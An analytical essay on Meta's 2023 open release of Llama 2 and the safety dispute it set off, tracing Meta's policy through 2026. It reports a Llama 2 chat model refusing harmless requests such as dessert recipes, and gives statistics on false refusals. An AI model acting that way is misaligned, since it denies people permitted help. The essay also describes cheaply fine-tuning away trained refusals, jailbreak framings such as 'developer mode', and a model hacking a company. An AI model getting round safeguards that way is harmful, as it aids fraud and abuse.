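# Kelsey Piper and Meta on the open release of Llama 2 (2023)

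## What did Meta release in July 2023, and what can people do with a model's weights?

Llama 2 is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, released it on 18 July 2023 and let almost anyone download it for free, for research or business. In early August the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in Vox that the release was more dangerous than it looked, because users can undo Meta's safety work on the model. Meta and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, held that openness makes AI safer and prevents a few companies from controlling it.

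A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program combines the weights with the user's text to compute which fragment of text, or token, is likely to come next. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software then runs the model on a passage, compares its guess with the token that really follows, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the guess. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2*, the technical paper released with the models, that they repeated this over 2 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 million hours of processor time for the whole family. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

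This first, expensive phase produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. It doesn't reliably refuse any kind of request, because nobody has trained it to.

Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. For the first round, Meta's contractors supplied 27,540 sample prompts with good answers. A chat model is a base model that has been fine-tuned enough to hold a conversation, follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. Outsiders who have the weights can fine-tune a model too, far more cheaply than they could train one from scratch. Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo wrote in *Open-Source LLMs*, a June 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, that it takes a few hours on a mid-priced laptop. The same procedure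 can make a model more polite, better at tax law, or more likely to help with fraud.

### The same request to a hosted model and to a downloaded one

One test prompt in Meta's paper is a request for a scam email seeking 10,000 dollars. If a user sends it to a closed model, meaning one whose weights stay with the developer, the request goes to the developer's computers. A filter, which is a separate program that screens text, may block it there. If it gets through, the model may refuse, because fine-tuning has trained it to. If the model complies, another filter may block the email before it reaches the user. The service can also log the exchange, so that staff who notice forty such requests from one account can close the account. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can change the model for every user at once.

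The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls such layering "defence-in-depth". In the tests it covers, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't make it safe, but it gives the developer several chances to stop a misuse and usually some chance of finding out about it.

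When a user runs a downloaded copy of the chat model, requests never leave the user's machine. Meta receives no log, has no account to close and cannot alter the copy. A filter runs only if the user installs one. Meta published sample code for screening inputs and outputs, which is useful to a company building a customer-service bot, but a swindler has no reason to use it. The only safeguard left is the chat model's training to refuse some requests, which is part of the weights. The base model lacks that training.

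The same weights can also run behind a service. Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and customers who used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud could add Microsoft's content filters. For those customers, Llama 2 was fairly similar to a closed model, but a person with bad intentions had no reason to use Azure.

### The models and the licence

Meta published Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and released a base model and a chat model at each size. It also trained a version with 34 billion parameters but held it back. Touvron and colleagues attribute this in a footnote to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team", which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The largest model scored 68.9% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, close to the 70.0% scored by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT,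 but well below GPT-4's 86.4%. It was weaker than both at programming.

Meta chose not to filter toxic material out of Llama 2's training text, partly so that the models could be used for tasks like detecting hate speech, and partly because a model trained on such material needs fewer examples in later safety training. This made the base models more likely to produce toxic text. On ToxiGen, a benchmark that measures how often a model produces hateful text about social groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model did so in 24.6% of cases and the chat model in 0.01%. In the paper, Meta asks users to deploy the base models "only after significant safety tuning", but it had no means of checking whether they did.

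Meta had released the first version of Llama more narrowly. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* presented it on 24 February 2023 as a model to help researchers, who had to apply for access. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted it on the forum 4chan, where anyone could get it.

To download Llama 2, people filled in a form with their contact details and accepted Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. The licence lets them use, copy, modify and pass on the models for free, but not use Llama 2 or its output to improve a rival language model. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the files. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that passes that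 number later is not affected. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as the likely targets of this rule.

The licence also binds users to Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits uses including terrorism, child exploitation, malware, weapons development, fraud, disinformation, spam, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* noted at the time that such rules could be hard to enforce once the code was out. The rules probably do restrain identifiable businesses, which Meta can sue, but it is hard to see how they could stop an anonymous user who already has a copy.

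Meta called the release "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of the term, disagreed. Points 5 and 6 of that definition say a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that Llama 2's licence does both, because the 700-million clause excludes some commercial users and the use policy prohibits some kinds of work. OSI objects to the use policy because nobody can know beforehand what a technology will be good for, and work the policy bars, such as work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure, might be highly beneficial.

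OSI is clearly right about the definition of open source, and "open weights" describes Meta's release more precisely. The term means that anyone may download the model's numbers, even if the training data is not public, as was the case here, and the licence forbids some uses. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was still "a far more open release" than the field had lately seen from a leading model. The name matters less to the safety dispute than one might expect, because a licence that satisfied OSI would have left the weights just as available and removed the use policy, Meta's only legal means of restricting misuse.

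### How Meta trained the chat models to refuse

If trained refusals are the only safeguard in a downloaded copy, how Meta trained them matters a good deal. Touvron and colleagues describe three stages of that training.

The first was supervised fine-tuning. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out a harmful answer, choosing a type of risk (crime, hateful or harmful activity, unqualified advice) and a style of attack, such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. Then they wrote the answer the model should give. The model learned quickly, and after a few thousand examples its safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own. As Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out, these risks correspond closely to the prohibitions in the use policy, so Meta was training into the weights many of the restrictions it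 also imposed by contract.

At that point the team moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators no longer wrote answers. They wrote a hostile prompt, looked at competing answers from the model and picked the safest. From these choices Meta trained a second model, the safety reward model, whose only output is a score for a given answer. Its training minimises, for each pair of answers,

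−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, this quantity is close to zero. When the order is wrong it is large, and training pushes the scores apart. The chat model then practised against the scores: it produced several answers to a prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on whichever scored best. Later versions added an algorithm that adjusts the weights more directly towards high-scoring answers.

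A model that refused everything would get excellent safety scores, so Meta trained a separate reward model for helpfulness and needed a rule for combining the two scores. The rule used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for everything else. On Meta's own test set, the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

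The last stage was context distillation. A chat model gives safer answers when a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" comes before the prompt. Meta generated answers with such a line in place, then deleted the line and fine-tuned the model on the prompts and the safer answers, so that it behaved as though the instruction were always there. Using this method on every prompt made the model vague and preachy, so the team kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

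When asked for a scam email, an early version of the model wrote one in full, posing as a robbed traveller who needed money to get home. The final version declined and suggested more ethical ways to communicate online.

### What the tests found

More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell over several rounds from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one every 33 minutes to one every two hours or so. That is a real improvement, but a patient person could still get a violating answer in an afternoon. Touvron and colleagues call the results of tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons marginal and say they were mitigated, but don't publish the details. The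 red-teamers attacked by writing prompts, as a customer of a hosted service would. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected soon after the release that this was the wrong test for a model whose users can also retrain it.

For its main comparison with other models, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters marked each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if a majority gave it a 1 or a 2. The Llama 2 chat models did at least as well as every rival. Mowshowitz read the chart as showing violation rates of roughly 4% for Llama 2 and 7% for ChatGPT. Meta wrote both the prompts and the marking standards, and it concedes in the paper that the standards probably favour its own models.

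The figure that drew the most disbelief was for the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. Meta used a program to detect refusals among the answers to its helpfulness prompts and found eight false ones, about 0.05% of the answers. Mowshowitz flatly rejected the number. He argued that two people would not agree that often on what counts as harmful, and that the paper's own appendix showed the model overreacting to certain words. It refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and it treated a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, as a question about sex.

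Both can be right, because the 0.05% describes only Meta's helpfulness set, and few everyday requests for help contain an alarming word. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had picked because they looked dangerous, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% as the team added safety data. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar independent test with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. The 70-billion-parameter chat model, with the standing instructions that Meta originally recommended, refused 38% outright and another 21.6% in part. Without those instructions, which Meta dropped after criticism, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. These prompts were designed to provoke false refusals, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would have met one, while Meta's helpfulness set very likely understates it.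 Nobody seems to have measured the rate for ordinary users. Meta did come to accept the complaint. When it released Llama 3 in April 2024, it cited feedback from developers and described the new model as "significantly less likely to falsely refuse" than Llama 2.

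## Why did Kelsey Piper call the release more dangerous than it looked?

Within days of Llama 2's release, people outside Meta had posted "uncensored" copies without the safety training, and the original's needless refusals gave even harmless users a reason to look for them. Meta had no way to stop people from posting these copies, which is central to Kelsey Piper's case against the release. Piper was then a senior writer at Future Perfect, Vox's section on global problems, including the risks of new technology.

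The headline of her August 2023 article calls Meta's move "more dangerous than you think", and the line beneath it reads: "If AI really is risky, then opening it up could be a major mistake." Six months later Kelsey Piper (2024) went back to the subject in a Future Perfect newsletter, with Llama 2 as an example. Put as steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Llama 2's chat models turn down harmful requests because Meta trained them to.
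2. Anyone who has the weights can train them to stop.
3. Red-teaming the version that Meta published is therefore a poor guide to what people will actually run.
4. Once the weights are out, nobody can take them back.
5. So if AI is dangerous, or becomes dangerous, releasing it openly is a serious mistake.

The newsletter covers the retraining and the fact that the release can't be undone. The doubts about red-teaming come from the 2023 article, at least according to a ChatGPT summary of it in the forum thread *Examining the Implications of Meta's Decision to Open Source Llama 2*.

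Piper acknowledges that open source has considerable benefits. In the newsletter, she calls the open release of research a cornerstone of progress in programming and says it spreads access to AI, weakens governments that censor, and lets important research continue without company interference. She describes AI researchers as deeply torn, and she doesn't call for a ban. The closest proposal comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, who told her that the law should place some liability on open-source developers, after much more debate about which harms should count.

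### Refusals that users can remove, or never download

People who want a closed model to misbehave usually have to trick it. Piper's examples include telling the model that it is in "developer mode" or that a blind grandmother needs help with a CAPTCHA. Developers close these loopholes as they find them. Open weights make such tricks unnecessary because users can retrain the model. Jeffrey Ladish, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, told Piper that a few hundred training examples were enough to make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests, and that retraining the largest model cost about $200. People who can't do this themselves can wait for someone else to upload a retrained version to Hugging Face. WYSU (2026) reported that the process has since become even easier.

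Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who had rejected Meta's false-refusal figure, wrote that users with the weights could reverse Meta's fine-tuning with their own. Some of his readers thought it was misleading to talk about removing safeguards. One replied that users didn't need to do this, because Meta had also published the base models, which had no refusals to remove. Another writer, who had used the same phrasing, admitted not having known this and agreed to change it.

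The objection is correct, and it strengthens Piper's argument.

The claim that users can train refusals away holds only while fine-tuning stays cheap and nobody invents a refusal that survives it. Researchers are trying to invent one, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists tamper-resistant designs among the promising ideas, along with "machine unlearning", which erases selected material from a trained model. But even a tamper-proof chat model would have made no difference to a swindler who could download the base model under the same licence. The claim should be that anyone with the weights can run Llama 2 without refusals, either by removing them or by using the base model, which never had any.

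The original wording is right when a developer publishes only a chat model, and in that case research on tamper resistance matters a lot. For Llama 2, a lasting safeguard would have had to be part of the base model, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training text, but Meta had chosen not to filter out even toxic text.

The writer who accepted the correction added that the chat models were arguably more dangerous than the base models, because a user can strip out the refusals and keep a model that is easy to direct. A chat model can be told to write a scam email, while someone using a base model has to write the opening of the email and hope for a suitable continuation.

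### What Meta's red team could find out

Meta's red-teamers, who included people from outside the company according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023), attacked the model with prompts. Mowshowitz thought such attacks fairly simulated real conditions for closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. But Llama 2's users could also retrain the model, and he expected many to do so precisely to get what Meta had trained it to withhold. He wrote in July 2023 that the red team's test was not very complete or effective if the team had no chance to retrain the model too.

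One of Meta's decisions suggests that it did not think about testing in this way. When it held back the 34-billion-parameter model for lack of red-teaming, it held back the base version too. A reader of Mowshowitz's found this puzzling, because the explanation makes sense only for the chat version. Presumably Meta treated a good result for a chat model as clearance for both, although one can learn very little from that result about a base model with no safety training.

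Meta's tests had some value. A model may fail to explain how to make a nerve agent because it refuses or because it doesn't know how. A few hundred examples can remove a refusal, but they are unlikely to teach a model chemistry it never learned. A finding that the model lacks some knowledge should therefore hold for most modified copies too, while a finding that it only refuses applies just to the published version.

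The distinction matters most for the weapons tests, where Meta reported only marginal issues. Outsiders can't tell why they were marginal. If Llama 2 contained little information about weapons, the result was reassuring about every copy. But if Meta had trained the model to decline, that protection disappeared once someone retrained the model or used the base version. A more informative test would have given the red team the weights and some computing time, let them build the most harmful version they could, and compared the help it gave with what a person can find through a search engine.

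### Flaws that some users want to keep

Piper wrote in the newsletter that there are "no takebacks" after a release, because the creator can delete the model but other people will keep using their copies. This had already happened to Meta with the first Llama, after it leaked on 4chan.

Mowshowitz added that the lack of a recall is worse because people keep finding better ways to modify models, so a model that looks safe on the day of its release might become dangerous years later. A developer who publishes weights is therefore betting that no future technique will make the model dangerous. But newer models overtake old ones and defenders get better tools, so a model that is harmless at release will probably matter less each year. How seriously to take the risk depends on how capable the model was at release.

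In ordinary open-source software, publishing the code often helps people find and fix flaws. If a volunteer finds a hole in a web server that lets intruders read customers' passwords, the companies that run the server will install the fix because they want the hole closed. Suppose instead that someone finds a phrase that gets Llama 2 to write scam emails. Meta can publish a corrected model, and a bank that uses Llama 2 for customer service will probably switch to it, but a swindler will keep the old one. Mowshowitz argued that a user who wants the flaw won't agree to a repair. The flaw harms the people who receive the emails, and they have no say in which version the swindler runs.

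This difference affects only some flaws. Nearly everyone wants a model that makes fewer factual mistakes, so openness can help fix those much as it helps fix flaws in a web server. Users also wanted Meta to fix false refusals, but the quickest remedy was an uncensored copy, which also removed the sensible refusals. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that overly strict safety training could therefore make open models less safe overall. That seems plausible, though it is a prediction about users' behaviour and the reader offered no measurements.

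### Llama 2 and the models after it

None of these steps establishes that Llama 2 was dangerous. Piper's headline is fairly categorical, but the line beneath it is conditional and says only that opening AI up "could be" a mistake. In the newsletter she wrote that malicious people could use the AI systems of early 2024 for "some unconscionable and horrifying things", but that these were "still very limited". Her most prominent example was the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that had just spread online. Those came from image generators, which raise the same problem of control as Llama 2 but have different uses.

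Piper's larger worry was the more powerful systems that companies were spending billions on. She quoted the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who placed existing systems "on the side of the internet," meaning that people can do harm with them but exhaustive legal restrictions make no sense. Cotra thought AI might soon be much more like nuclear weapons, which no society lets civilians own.

Mowshowitz also distinguished Llama 2's immediate risk from its later effects. He called it "both inevitable and harmless" for now, and worried mainly that it would strengthen the field of open models and lead Meta towards more dangerous releases. Evidence available soon afterwards supports his mild verdict on Llama 2. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported that a group of researchers who reviewed the subject found very little sign that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or tools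 without AI did. Piper's argument against releasing Llama 2 therefore rests mostly on the precedent it set.

Ladish told Piper that nobody knew when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, but that Meta still had a duty to evaluate Llama 2 and weigh the risks against the benefits. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Axios that the company does not automatically open its models, and he had written a week earlier that safety sometimes requires keeping a model closed. The two sides were therefore closer in principle than the headline suggests, but they disagreed about how near the danger was and whether leaving powerful AI to a few companies would be worse, as LeCun believed.

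Scott Alexander makes a case for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models turn out to be under control and the open ones dangerous, he argues, people can use the closed ones in those six months to warn others and prepare defences. He is neutral on open weights and doubts they will be sustainable in the long run, but sees no need to put political effort into a ban now. This is a serious answer to Piper, since the first dangerous open model need not come as a surprise. But somebody has to act on the warning, because six months' notice is of little use if the developer publishes the weights anyway and the defences aren't ready.

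Cotra said in Piper's newsletter that most systems too dangerous to publish were probably too dangerous to train at all under the labs' usual practices, because the weights might leak or be stolen, or people might do harm through the developer's own service. On this view, a company that keeps its weights closed may still be acting recklessly.

Piper's more recent work emphasizes dangers in how AI is developed. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, an article for The Argument, Piper (2026) warns that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI, with less and less human oversight. She calls for regulating the companies building it. Both companies keep their leading models closed, so the danger she describes arises before any decision about open release. There is no sign that she has withdrawn her argument about open weights.

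## Why did Meta and Yann LeCun think openness was safer?

Yann LeCun also distrusted companies that build powerful AI in secret, but his remedy was to publish the weights. Neither he nor Meta seems to have answered Piper's article directly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his colleagues defended Llama 2 in the days around its release, before the article appeared, and LeCun aimed his later remarks at other critics. Piper's argument was conditional ("If AI really is risky"), so it matters whether Meta and LeCun each accepted or denied that premise in their own arguments.

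### More people looking for faults

When Llama 2 came out, Zuckerberg wrote that open software is safer because "more people can scrutinize it to identify and fix potential issues". Ghaffary gave reasons to believe this in a Vox explainer the following week, *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model*. Outsiders can only send prompts to a closed model, but with the weights they can also study how it produces its answers and test fixes. Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, which worked with Meta on the release, said that people need to be able to study a model to audit it and analyze its risks properly. Stability AI took about a week to build a model on top of Llama 2 that beat the original on some tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, told Vox that working in the open makes developers more responsive to threats.

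This argument starts from the same supposition as Piper's, that AI is risky. If it is, there are faults to find, and Meta's 350 red-teamers will have missed some. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan added that a closed model used in thousands of apps creates a "monoculture", in which one trick for getting past the model's refusals works in all of them. That is a fair point against relying on GPT-4 for everything, but apps that share an open model also share its flaws, and no single developer can fix all those apps at once.

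Mowshowitz gave the best reply, which is that someone who wants the model to have a flaw won't install the fix. Al-Dahle's assurances don't resolve this problem. He listed red-teaming, fine-tuning and usage guidelines, and Meta promised to keep fine-tuning the model after release, but the improvements would reach only people who chose to download them.

Researchers also don't need everyone else to have the weights in order to scrutinise a model. Meta could answer that it tried restricting access to the first Llama, which leaked a week after the announcement. The leak is a real problem for anyone who favours restricted access, but it shows only that such access is hard to maintain. Meta also withheld the training data, which researchers told Ghaffary was crucial for measuring bias, so they could not scrutinise the model as fully as they wanted.

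### Models that were "quite stupid"

The day after the release, Nick Clegg told the BBC that the hype had run ahead of the technology. *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...* (Taylor, 2023) reports him saying that many warnings of existential threats concern models that "don't currently exist". He called the models Meta was releasing "quite stupid" in many ways and described them as giant auto-fill tools with no autonomous intelligence. Zuckerberg had said something similar on Lex Fridman's podcast before the release. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, he pointed to the systems' limited abilities and to the much larger models at Google and OpenAI.

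Clegg denied the "if", at least for 2023. This is a pretty good defence of Llama 2, and Piper herself thought the systems of the time were very limited. But Clegg was talking about machines that act for themselves, and a swindler doesn't need one to write a scam email. Zuckerberg's comparison with larger models is also weaker than it looks, because Google and OpenAI could still refuse a request or close an account.

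The argument also weakens as models improve. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described a downloadable model that excels at long tasks and complex software engineering. Meta might defend that release on other grounds, but it couldn't plausibly call the model an auto-fill tool.

Zuckerberg seems to have anticipated this. On the same podcast, he acknowledged that Meta would have to reconsider open release if AI reached superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond those of humans. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already drawn a stricter conclusion from much the same premise, and the two differed mainly on when to stop releasing models openly. Sutskever told The Verge earlier in 2023 that if you expect AI to become extremely potent, "then it just does not make sense to open-source."

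### Control by a few companies

LeCun thought the worst outcome would be a handful of companies controlling AI. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes a post he addressed to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three researchers who had warned about AI's dangers. He wrote that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, and he accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of seeking favourable regulation under the guise of safety.

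This argument rests on a prediction that people will talk to a virtual assistant instead of going to Google or Facebook, a future LeCun described in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*. Whoever decides how the assistant behaves would then influence most of what people read and learn. LeCun expected regulation of open models to leave that power with a few firms in the United States and China, which he thought would harm democracy and cultural diversity. He wanted people everywhere to contribute to shared models, much as volunteers write Wikipedia.

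Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published eight days before Llama 2, attacks a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to rule out misuse is to keep the weights private and offer the public a restricted service. But people who hold the weights can do far more than customers of the service. If AI becomes enormously powerful, Howard thinks this gap will be unsustainable. Anyone who cares about money or power will try to get the full model by spending about $100 million to train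 one, by bribery, blackmail or theft, or by rising to a position in the company or government department that controls it. The world's strongest technology would then be controlled by people who could afford to build it or were unscrupulous enough to steal it.

He would rather regulate what people do with AI. The person who causes harm would be liable, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. The maker of a general-purpose tool would not be liable for other people's crimes. Andrew Critch suggested nearly the opposite when he told Piper that open-source developers could bear some liability.

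This is the most serious answer to Piper because Howard accepts that AI may be very dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the more powerful AI becomes, the worse it is to leave it with a few companies.

But LeCun's confidence in openness rests on the observation that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. That reasoning works if many defenders can outweigh a few attackers, as they often can with bugs in a web server, but less well if one attacker can do great harm before anyone has a defence. With a new pathogen, for example, how fast somebody can make a vaccine matters more than how many well-meaning people have the same model.

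Publishing weights also shares only some of the developer's power, because the developer still has more processors than its users and probably a newer model. A good published model may be enough for LeCun's purpose, since a country could use it to run an assistant in its own language without asking an American company. Howard's argument is about access to the most powerful AI, so publishing a second-best model would narrow the gap between developers and everyone else but not close it.

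Both sides also claim that the other's mistake would be permanent. Piper says that nobody can take back released weights, while Howard warns that restricting models might be impossible to undo, because the favoured companies would become too powerful to challenge. Piper's claim is closer to plain fact, since a government can in principle break up a company or force it to share its technology, but it can't practically delete every copy of a file. Howard's fear becomes more plausible the more powerful one expects AI to be, and he would say that no government could take on a company that controlled such powerful AI.

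### Whether AI would want to take over

LeCun went further than Clegg, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity "preposterous". He told Fast Company Middle East that language models didn't understand the world, couldn't plan, and failed at simple tasks that a 10-year-old picks up in minutes. He also didn't expect smarter machines to want power. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals evolved the urge to dominate because they had to compete to survive, and that a machine without that history needn't have it.

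The remark about planning no longer holds up, as Meta's own description of Muse Spark Open shows. The point about domination doesn't depend on it, since a system can plan well without seeking power. The usual reply is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system might seek control as a means to its goal. That dispute is unresolved, but much of Piper's case doesn't depend on it, because a human user with bad motives can use the system to do harm.

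LeCun conceded that giving the technology away risks abuse. He compared the models of 2023 to a car that goes three miles an hour and crashes often. A faster car is scarier, he said, but in many ways safer if it has brakes, seatbelts and airbags. The Decoder reports that he was working on a design that people could control through objectives and guardrails.

This may be a sound plan for a system that stays with a responsible developer. With open weights, whoever runs a copy controls its objectives and guardrails. Drivers maintain their brakes because they could be hurt if the brakes failed, but a person who uses a model to defraud strangers isn't hurt by the fraud.

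LeCun had a separate reason for not worrying about terrorists. In an interview with Wired, which Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried About Open Source* summarises, he said they would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) in a place nobody could detect. With that many GPUs, the 3.3 million processor hours behind the whole Llama 2 family would take about ten weeks, so his figure is a reasonable estimate of what it takes to *train* such models. But Meta spared everyone that expense by publishing them, and retraining one to drop its refusals was cheap by comparison. LeCun may have meant that terrorists would need the processors to build something much more dangerous than Llama 2, which is a more convincing argument. He thought it was impossible to keep the technology from hostile states anyway.

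When Hinton compared open-source AI to nuclear weapons, LeCun answered that AI is designed "to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities". Howard similarly objects to the word "proliferation", since people who copy software normally call it installing or sharing. Both are right that the comparison hides what civilians would lose if language models were kept from them, since they lose nothing useful by not having bombs.

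However, the comparison is about how much harm an owner can do with a thing, and its intended purpose doesn't settle that. Owners of 2023 models could not do very much harm with them. Ajeya Cotra told Piper the same, but expected that to change with later systems. LeCun's retort doesn't address that forecast.

### What Meta stood to gain

Openness suited Meta's business. Meta's revenue came mainly from advertising, and in 2023 it didn't depend on selling access to models as OpenAI did. Ghaffary explains that outside engineers would improve the published models and Meta could use the results in its own apps, without putting all its resources into catching up with OpenAI and Google. The Decoder compares the plan to Android, the phone system that Google gives away, since Meta can earn money from services around Llama if developers everywhere build on it. Zuckerberg said openly in 2024 that releasing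 Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way it would for closed providers (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

An interest like this doesn't refute the argument. Who profits has no bearing on whether outsiders find faults faster than employees do, or whether a monopoly on AI would threaten democracy. If a commercial interest were enough to refute an argument, OpenAI's case for secrecy would fail too, since OpenAI sells access. Mike Masnick takes a sensible position in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He agrees with nearly everything Zuckerberg says about open models, but considers him the last person to trust with the job.

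Meta's business interest in openness matters when the company asks people to take its word, as with the weapons tests it didn't publish. It is also a reason to expect the policy to change when the business does. By 2026 the business had changed to include a paid service through which developers use Meta's models.

### From Llama to Muse

Dataconomy quotes a 2024 podcast in which Zuckerberg said that Meta would stop releasing models openly if "some qualitative change" in a model's abilities made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he sounded more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source". LeCun was still at Meta then, but announced in November that he was leaving to found his own company.

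In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could use it outside Meta's own products. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. A downloaded copy would presumably run without some of those protections.

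Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes its licence as permissive. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the kind of use policy that OSI had objected to in Llama 2. On the same day Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that gives the fullest account of the company's position since Llama 2.

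The essay makes LeCun's argument about concentration on a larger scale. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court while in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Likewise, he says, the sole owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, whereas a world full of such hackers would repair its systems. He adds that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and in some cases better models, and that companies dealing with recent attacks, including Hugging Face, had used open models to patch their systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that a Meta model had hacked another company days before.

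The lawyer example works because each lawyer can answer the other in the same courtroom. Defenders against a biological attack don't get the same chance, and Zuckerberg is less sure of himself on biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, calls for humility, and proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". A company can do that with a closed model, but the adjustment would come too late for a model whose weights Meta has already published.

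Zuckerberg's essay came three years after Piper's article, yet it never mentions that people who download a model can remove its safeguards. He repeats the 2023 claim that open systems are more secure because people can find faults and easily upgrade, but he doesn't consider users who don't want to upgrade. He does offer one new check, in which Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

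The essay also gives openness a different purpose. LeCun wanted open weights so that no company would control everyone's assistant. Zuckerberg supports open models too, but his main promise is a free or cheap personal agent, run by Meta, for billions of people. That would spread the use of AI very widely while leaving much of the control with Meta.

Meta's releases in October 2026 followed the same pattern. It introduced its strongest model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model, and a few days later published the weights of the weaker Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, explained that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This policy is defensible and fairly close to what a cautious reader of Piper might recommend, but it is hard to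 reconcile with Howard's argument because it preserves the gap between those who hold the best model and everyone else.

The new licence is stricter than Muse Glimmer's. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it includes a use policy and requires companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month to negotiate separate terms if they build the model into their products. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

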